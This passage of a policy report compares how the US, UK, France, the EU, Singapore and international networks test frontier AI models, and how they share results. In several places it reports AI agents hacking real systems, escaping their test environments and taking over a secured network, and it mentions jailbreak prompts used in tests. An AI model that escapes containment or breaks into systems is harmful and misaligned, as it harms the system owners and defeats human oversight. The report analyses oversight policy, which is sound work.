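Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the June export order, but that its results had little effect on the decision. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The American testers may have found less, or they may have reported their findings privately.

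In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

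CAISI was never legally independent. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, answers to the president and rewrote its instructions in 2025 without asking Congress. But an informal arrangement makes interference harder to trace. If a White House official asks by phone for a milder conclusion, there may be no written order for Congress to request later.

### What the companies promised in September

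On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump and the companies met after a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked real systems.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: company controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside auditors then check whether those controls work, and an independent committee of each company's board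 reviews reports on progress.

The audits are the main improvement over the White House commitments of 2023, which did not specify who would audit the companies. But TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the companies can apparently choose their own auditors and do not have to publish the findings. A company could hire a lenient auditor, or replace a strict one after a bad report, without the public finding out.

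The document sets no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding", and his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. He also announced a board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it. He may have meant the companies' own board committees, in which case no new public body will check anything.

The pledge and the government's testing agreements cover different companies. Microsoft agreed to CAISI testing in May but declined to sign the pledge, as did Amazon. Meta and Nvidia signed the pledge but have no publicly announced testing agreements. The two systems also examine different things. Auditors under the pledge check a company's controls, so a company could pass the audit even if its model would alarm a government tester.

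### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on social media. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had no statutory authority, budget or place in government, and that it answered to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. In November the White House said Trump had formally established it. A president can organise his own officials this way, but doing so gives him no new powers over companies.

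Trump gave the force the job of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. He did not mention testing. Its four leaders already have a stake in the subject through their main jobs:

- Jay Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence. Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security made the holder of that office jointly responsible, with NSA's director, for standard testing methods.
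- Emil Michael is the Pentagon official who wrote the memo that justified labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, over agents that escaped their test environments.
- Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office, which could help agencies hire testers.

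The task force might still shape testing through the companies. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American stockbrokers must generally belong to a self-regulatory body that can fine or expel them, and the SEC can overrule its decisions. An AI version without compulsory membership or a regulator able to overrule it would depend on its members' willingness to comply.

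### The case for a security agency

NSA knows how foreign hackers work. A civilian tester without that knowledge might build a careful test of the wrong attack. NSA can also act faster when a finding is secret, because its staff already have clearances and secure buildings where they can discuss it.

These advantages apply mainly to hacking. The Energy Department knows the most about nuclear weapons, and testing for biological risk depends largely on laboratory trials with ordinary volunteers, which an intelligence agency is poorly placed to run. Secrecy also has a commercial cost. A foreign bank may wonder whether NSA altered an American model during a month of testing, much as American officials worry about Chinese technology. A secret review gives the developer little evidence to reassure the bank.

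Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists argues that if NSA's director both sets and applies the threshold, nobody outside the process will have the expertise to catch errors. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model that NSA wants released quickly scores 62%. If the agency then raised the threshold to 65%, outsiders could not tell whether it had corrected a badly designed test or favoured the developer.

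Other agencies combine these roles without much trouble. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes car safety standards and crash-tests cars, but it publishes the crash data, so manufacturers and researchers can challenge its conclusions. NSA's dual role is riskier because the benchmark is classified. The government could reduce the risk by separating the two roles or by publishing more about how NSA carries them out.

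### The case for a civilian institute

Representative Lori Trahan argued in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework, according to Nolan. A civilian institute can publish its methods, hire people who don't want a security clearance, and work with foreign institutes and universities. Developers have reason to be more open with a tester that does not use their models for spying.

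A civilian testing body is not necessarily open. CAISI was a civilian body when the White House reportedly stopped its reports in 2026. If Congress wants a tester that can be "seen and questioned", it has to require publication by law, protect the director from dismissal over an unwelcome finding, and provide enough money. Three proposals from 2026 differ widely.

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress by summer 2026 |
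|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Write CAISI's present duties into law, allow it up to $20 million, and order a study of moving it out of NIST | House Science Committee took it up in late June |
| Great American AI Act | Authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors | Draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, not introduced |
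| FRONTIER Act | Create a civilian-led federal framework for frontier AI | New bipartisan bill in August |

The first bill is the most modest because a House rule stopped members from adding more money. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". The bill may still be worthwhile, because researchers are more likely to join an office that the next Commerce Secretary cannot abolish unilaterally. But even $20 million would be about a quarter of AISI's budget.

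The draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. It has stalled because it would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats will accept. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, State or War. Energy has supercomputers and weapons scientists, and it does not share the Commerce Department's mission of promoting American business. Moving it to the War Department would bring back the conflict between testing a model and using it.

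Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

A civilian institute also needs classified information to test for some dangers. It can get this through partnerships, as CAISI does through the TRAINS Taskforce and AISI does with British intelligence. In his letter, Budd praises NSA's expertise and asks that NSA and CAISI work together. If NSA wrote the secret hacking tasks and CAISI chose the threshold, ran the tests and published a summary, neither agency would control the result alone.

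### Assessors outside government

Liu would leave the final decision to federal agencies but have federally funded research and development centres assess the developers' models as outside assessors. These centres do long-term research for a sponsoring agency. Liu names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

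This makes them independent of the companies, but all four work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes NSA. NSA also sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A laboratory that depends on the department for most of its income may hesitate to report that NSA's benchmark is badly designed. Congress could reduce that dependence by paying for the assessments separately and having the centres send their reports to CAISSI and the intelligence committees as well as to NSA.

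Private testing firms have the opposite conflict of interest, since developers pay them. The market is also small, so one firm's mistakes can affect several developers. Irregular has tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Reflection. Nolan reports that a configuration error by Irregular, like the one in its OpenAI tests, let a Meta model break into another company's system in summer 2026. AISI also had an accident that summer, so the problem is not limited to private testers. A licence could require any assessor, public or private, to meet basic containment rules before handling a dangerous model.

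Liu compares the proposal to the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the government has used since 2011 to check the security of cloud services. A cloud company first documents how its protections meet the security controls in a NIST catalogue. An accredited assessor tests whether the protections work, and a federal agency reads the evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can then reuse the evidence. After approval, the company must keep checking for weaknesses and reporting them.

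FedRAMP shows that the government can have different bodies set a standard, test against it and decide whether to approve a service. It also shows that testing can be partly public, since anyone can read the rules and see which services are approved, while detailed reports on a service's weaknesses stay restricted. Its assessors are less independent than Liu's would be, because the cloud company usually picks and pays them. Accreditation reduces this problem, because an assessor that does careless work can lose the right to do assessments.

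The comparison has limits. FedRAMP mostly verifies that a company has specified protections, such as encryption, whereas a danger test looks for abilities that perhaps nobody predicted. FedRAMP authorisation has often taken many months, far longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. A cloud company that skips FedRAMP loses federal customers but can still sell to everyone else, so a similar scheme for AI would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model to the public.

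Purchasing could still be a good place to start. According to NIST, its centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluations of AI that federal agencies buy. Most large developers want those sales, and the government can set conditions on its own contracts without new powers over private releases.

### The case for as little review as possible

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the administration is already doing too much. He calls the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The June export order and OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 lend some support to this charge. But part of Thierer's complaint is about secrecy, and publishing the rules would largely address that part, because developers could plan for them and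 object when officials depart from them.

The White House defends its approach as cooperation. At the September signing, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them, and that the Justice Department, FBI and CIA would catch people who misuse them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the pledge "in many ways a positive step" but sees unanswered questions about how to govern frontier AI.

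Developers know their models best and can fix a problem the day they find it, but the claim that outsiders cannot examine the models is much weaker. AISI took four days to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over AISI's hardest network, and developers include AISI's findings in their own safety reports. Catching criminals after an attack also does little to help a hospital whose computers have already stopped working.

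Companies police themselves badly when safety conflicts with a deadline. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked Hugging Face, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. An outside tester with no stake in the launch date would have had less reason to hurry.

Lawsuits could give developers some incentive to prevent harm even without any review. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic has warned investors about unpredictable legal claims. Unlike a fixed government test, the threat of damages lets developers choose the cheapest way to prevent harm. But it deters a company only from harm it could afford to pay for. No developer could compensate everyone affected by a pandemic, so the case for outside testing before release is strongest for the most extreme risks.

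### What could be public

Some parts of a review would help an attacker much more than others, but much of the dispute over secrecy is about whether to publish or withhold the review as a whole.

| Information | Help to an attacker | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the review and each agency's role | Almost none | Now |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Very little | Now |
| Number of reviews, their length and how many models passed the threshold | Very little | Every year |
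| Summary results for each model | Some | At release, or later if defenders need time |
| Test questions and answers | Considerable | Not while the test is in use |
| Working exploits and unpatched flaws | Direct | After repair, if at all |

The first three alone would answer many of the critics. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complains that the public cannot see who is shaping the framework or judge whether the benchmarks are any good. Officials could name the companies they consulted without revealing any test questions. The intelligence office that Clayton now leads has made similar disclosures since 2014, publishing yearly counts of secret surveillance orders and their targets without naming the people involved.

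Whether to publish summary results is harder to decide. A report that one model is far better at hacking than its rivals might encourage spies to steal it or criminals to look for ways around its safeguards. But developers already advertise such abilities. OpenAI itself announced GPT-6.2 Astra's "Critical" rating, and AISI then published the model's success rate, speed and cost on Zero Energy. Neither publication gave readers the means to repeat the attack. A government summary would add little to what attackers know, and customers could use it to check the developer's claims.

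The threshold is harder to publish, because a company that knew the exact cutoff score could train its model to score just below it. NSA could instead describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI does when it defines "Critical" by the kinds of systems a model can break into. Developers would know roughly what counts as dangerous without knowing the exact tasks or scores.

Test questions and exploits should stay secret, but NSA need not be the only body that sees them. The intelligence committees of Congress, which already oversee secret programmes, could receive the full results, including every case in which NSA changed the threshold or overruled an assessor. The committees could then publish the number of such cases.

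## How do other governments test models, and what do they share?

The UK tests frontier models through a civilian institute that works closely with British intelligence agencies but can't make a company hand over a model. The European Union can demand access to a model, but its AI law excludes national security uses. Governments share testing software and advice on methods fairly freely. They share much less about unreleased models, and no public agreement requires a country to accept another's test in place of its own.

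### The British institute

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research organisation inside government, not a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and that only new legislation could give it that power.

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government abolished in 2026. The government's archive page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, lists its successors as a new business and science department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. AISI's website still named the old department at the end of November, although the Cabinet Office had by then issued several of the main announcements about the institute.

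AISI has £66 million a year, about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It may get part of another £500 million that the Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement gives one total for all of these, so AISI's share could be small.

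The institute's leaders come from both AI companies and intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director earlier in 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief scientist and research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, once head of governance at OpenAI, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both jobs at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the institute's directors, and they briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in a public letter (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

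These testers know how developers work and what spies can do, but they may be friendly with staff at the companies they assess, or hope to work there later.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle changed the institute's name in a speech at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), from the aerospace, defence and security trade body ADS, reproduces the government's explanation that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

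Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that AISI would stop focusing on bias and free speech and turn to cybersecurity and crime. The tests probably changed less than the name did, since AISI had already tested American models for hacking ability in 2024 and still studies how AI systems might manipulate people, evade human control or copy themselves.

AISI's closest security partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. The NCSC helped AISI design its hardest simulated networks, and the two are also working out how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. Officials have said much less publicly about what the defence laboratory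 contributes.

Like the NSA, GCHQ both spies on foreign networks and defends its own country's. In Britain, however, developers deal with AISI, which is separate from GCHQ and publishes many of its findings. That separation would matter less if AISI passed the models on to GCHQ, and it is not publicly known whether its agreements with developers allow that.

### Seventeen days without new models

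AISI's dependence on goodwill became a problem in September 2026. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". AISI may already have been losing access before the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

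The official reason has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous to whoever patches last. But American and British hospitals run much of the same software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, so keeping AISI out could leave American users exposed to flaws too.

Testing in a strict order also leaves later testers less time before a launch. If American agencies take the full 30 days and the public release follows a week later, AISI has only that week to test. That would have been enough for its four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra, but not for slower kinds of test.

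The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day, Britain's AI minister confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The reported reversal does not prevent the White House from making the same request again.

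### France puts security officials in the steering group

France did not build a new laboratory. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which opened on January 31, 2025, coordinates four existing bodies, according to one of them, the national testing laboratory LNE (2025):

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
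- PEReN, a group of data scientists who help the government regulate online platforms
- LNE itself, which has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including robots and image-processing software.

The French prime minister's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for business. ANSSI is part of that secretariat, so security officials both help set the institute's priorities and do some of its work. But unlike the NSA and GCHQ, ANSSI only defends networks and leaves spying to other services, so a developer that reports a software flaw to it has less reason to fear that the agency will keep the flaw secret to use in an attack.

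The arrangement is cheap and quick to set up, and it gives testers experienced colleagues from the start. But each of the four bodies has another main job. INESIA has written advice for other institutes on this problem. When time, computing power and expertise are limited, it recommends first deciding which results would change somebody's decision, then running light tests before those that need more resources.

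### The EU can insist on access

Unlike AISI and the American centre, the European Union's testers can hold developers to legal duties, under the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The AI Office, a civilian part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, attack it in tests to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents.

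If the developer's information is not good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the source code or to the model through an online interface. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or recall a model. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

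The Act does not require anyone's approval before a release, so the AI Office might not learn of a danger until customers have the model. The Act also excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU countries keep responsibility for their own security. The AI Office can therefore examine security risks in a model that anyone in Europe can buy, such as whether it would help hackers, but not in a version that a company supplies only to the French army.

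The Commission can legally require access to a model, but it has no intelligence agency of its own, so national governments would have to supply classified knowledge of attack methods. AISI has intelligence contacts but relies on developers to grant access voluntarily.

### Singapore tests the whole product

In 2024, Singapore's government made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute. The institute is known mainly for tests across languages and tests of complete products. In 2026 it published a guide to evaluating AI systems rather than models. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guide, which covers how to choose the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment and combine human and automated grading.

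A country that buys most of its frontier models from abroad has good reason to concentrate on testing the products built on them. If a bank adds its customer records and some filters to an American model, for example, a test of the model alone can't show whether the bank's chatbot will give one customer's balance to another. The country can test the finished product without asking the model's developer for special access, but it learns little that way about what the model could do without safeguards.

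### Four things called a shared framework

Governments that say they want a common framework may mean common software, common methods, joint tests or acceptance of one another's results. These options require very different amounts of trust.

Using the same software is the least demanding way for governments to cooperate on testing. AISI's Inspect is an open-source program for running evaluations. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them (such as a single prompt or an agent with tools) and a rule for scoring. Inspect runs the tasks and logs what the model did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They want it to become the industry standard, partly because that would lower costs for new testing firms and give AISI lasting influence on the field.

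Two institutes that both use Inspect can exchange tasks and read each other's logs. They can still reach different conclusions about a model, because Inspect lets each institute choose how many tokens and attempts to allow.

In July 2026, NAAIMES, the international network of institutes, issued its first guide to testing methods. The guide, written mainly for outside evaluators, gives advice on the settings used to produce a model's answers and the criteria used to score them. Institutes can follow this agreed guidance without sharing any of their results.

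In a joint test, several institutes agree on the tasks, run them and compare their results. This reveals disagreements that a written guide may hide, because two teams can interpret the same advice differently.

A government would save the most work by accepting another country's test results. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration can rely on European inspections of drug factories instead of sending its own staff, but it first spent years checking each EU country's inspectorate. To do the same for AI, a government would need to know that its partner had tested the right version of the model, with the safeguards switched off and enough attempts allowed. The two would also have to agree on what counts as dangerous. AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-secured network is useful evidence for the NSA, but it doesn't show whether the model passes a secret American threshold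 that may be based on quite different tasks.

### What happened when institutes ran the same tests

The network has published three joint exercises, all meant mainly to work out how to test models. The exercises used models available to institutes in many countries.

| Date | Subject | Models | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and invented claims about a supplied text | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
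| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Two open-weight models | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | A mix of open-weight and closed models | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan |

In the 2024 pilot, members of what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes documented their methods so that they could compare them. Some ran the model with Inspect and others with Moonshot, a Singaporean testing toolkit unrelated to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi. Small differences in method affected the results, as did the techniques that hosting services use to make models run faster or more cheaply.

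Two laboratories can report different scores for the same model on the same questions because their graders differ. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, but one laboratory's grader accepts only a bare letter and rejects "B." with a full stop. If the model adds the full stop to 5% of its answers, that laboratory will report about 76%, while the other reports 80%. Readers could mistake the four-point gap for a real difference between models.

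The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says the exercise was meant to make evaluations work better across languages. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts for use in languages including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

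The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, but this result is harder to interpret because the AI grader's reliability varied with them too. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of prompts in every language, and the grader misjudges 3% of answers in English and 12% in Telugu. In each language, it is equally likely to misjudge safe and unsafe answers. The measured rate of unsafe answers would be about 8% in English (0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03) and about 16% in Telugu (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12), even though the model behaves the same in both.

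Human graders can catch such errors, but they need clear instructions, because two people may disagree about whether a vague answer to a criminal's question counts as help. Translating a prompt can also change the test slightly. For example, a literal translation of a prompt about stealing American Social Security numbers would make little sense in Kenya, so the translator has to find a local equivalent.

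The finding means that testing a model only in English can make its safeguards look stronger than they are, because an attacker can use whichever language works best. CAISI's results also varied by language when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking for Chinese state narratives.

The third exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the exercise aimed to develop better shared ways to test agents. The participants therefore focused on methodological problems and published no ranking of dangerous models. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

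Institutes have more trouble matching each other's results when they test agents than when they test chatbots, because there are more settings to match. Testers also have to choose an agent's tools, instructions, time limit and how often it may start again. Even one setting can greatly affect the results, as AISI found when it raised the token budget in its hacking tests. Two institutes that use different budgets could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is dangerous.

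### Is the United States still taking part?

The United States helped lead the first exercise but is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third. For the third, AISI names all nine of the network's other members.

The United States is still on the list of network members that AISI published after the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, and the guide completed at that meeting draws heavily on NIST's work. American testers also continue to work directly with AISI, as they did on Kimi K3 that month. This suggests that the US government prefers working with one capable institute to joining exercises with nine, although it has not explained its absence.

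After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind evaluation. Members now mostly compare tools, discuss open problems and write guidance, and they plan to turn next to testing agents. Governments can support this useful work without revealing anything about their own tests. The network has no published procedure for warning members that an unreleased model is dangerous.

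### What keeps governments from sharing more

Classification limits what governments can share and with whom. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared signals intelligence for decades through the Five Eyes alliance. Four of them belong to the AI network, whose other six members are outside the alliance. If a hacking test depended on a secret American source, the NSA might show it to GCHQ but could hardly present it at a network meeting. Even within the alliance, a country normally needs the supplier's permission before passing on a secret it has received.

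Secrecy can also be sensible for institutes without classified material. Canada's institute argues in its 2026 essay for as much transparency as possible, but accepts "selective disclosure", in which testers would explain what an evaluation was for and how they ran it but withhold data on weapons or hacking and the details of successful jailbreaks. A foreign institute could then judge whether a test was sound without being able to repeat it.

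Company confidentiality is a separate obstacle. A developer gives a particular institute access to an unreleased model for a particular purpose. If AISI shared the model or a detailed report with Japan's institute without permission, the developer might refuse it access to the next model, and AISI has no legal power to require it. The network's exercises avoided this problem because they did not depend on unreleased models, so they provide little evidence of how institutes would cooperate a week before a dangerous model's launch.

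Developers could solve part of this themselves by giving several trusted institutes access at once. But they would have to rely on every institute's security, and each extra copy or account would give spies another target. It would be safer for one institute to hold the access, run the others' questions, and share only the answers.

Allied governments also don't know how Executive Order 14409 applies to them. In August, when Axios asked about foreign governments' chances of becoming trusted partners, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply. The October reversal settled the matter in practice for Britain's AISI, but reports about it mention no other country, so Japanese or French officials would still have to guess. The June export order gave all these governments reason to worry, because it covered every foreign national and so, on its face, the staff of allied testing institutes.

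The EU is unusual because it has a strong legal power to examine models on its own market, so it doesn't need to be anyone's trusted partner. If the White House asked a company to keep a model from foreign testers while the Commission demanded access, the company would have to refuse one of them. It might find it easiest to delay the model's release in Europe, and European officials couldn't use their power on the model until it was released there.

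Britain has offered help that doesn't require sharing models. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham opened AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting in Miami. The AI minister had already given AISI a significant role in that work in his October 12 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). With AISI's help, a country without its own institute could learn to test released models well, but it would still depend on others for information about unreleased ones.

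### A line between Washington and Beijing

Countries that don't trust each other enough to test models together may still want to warn each other when something goes wrong. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical, though the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Both describe the dialogue as a place to exchange views on risks and benefits and provide for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

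The quoted passages contain no promise to test models, exchange results or give advance notice of a release. They also do not define an incident or specify who would answer a call. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the two presidents finished their summit without a formal AI agreement and argues that the two governments should start talking regularly before the first crisis.

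Such a channel could be used after testing accidents like those of summer 2026. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory's test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. In a quick call, American officials could explain the accident and pass on the technical details needed to stop the agent, without either side having to reveal how its models work. Beijing would have to believe the explanation, so practice with smaller incidents would help.

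### The Paris Call

In Paris on November 9, 2026, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration that covers testing and alerts. The Élysée, the French presidency, published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared standards, tools and methods. It would focus on loss of control and on misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

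A standard format would be an improvement, because results from different institutes are now hard to compare. The repository would suit software and descriptions of methods better than the tasks themselves, which could leak into training data. Each government decides for itself what is sensitive, so it could publish nothing about hacking and still claim to comply.

Developers promise to support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices and arrangements. This promise does not give AISI a right to access a model that a company prefers to withhold.

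The wording on alerts is weaker still. The declaration calls rapid alert systems essential, and companies and governments would use them to share information about cyber incidents, AI control incidents and early signs of serious harm. But the signers only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline for alerts, whereas Britain's planned cybersecurity law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, and the wording on alerts supports that complaint.

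The lists of signers differ. The Dutch government names nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news agency's report of Canada's announcement, names six countries, leaving out Britain and Japan, and ten companies. The call is open to new signers, which may explain the difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither, so a warning about a Google model or a new open-weight model from Beijing would have to come from someone who had not promised to send it.
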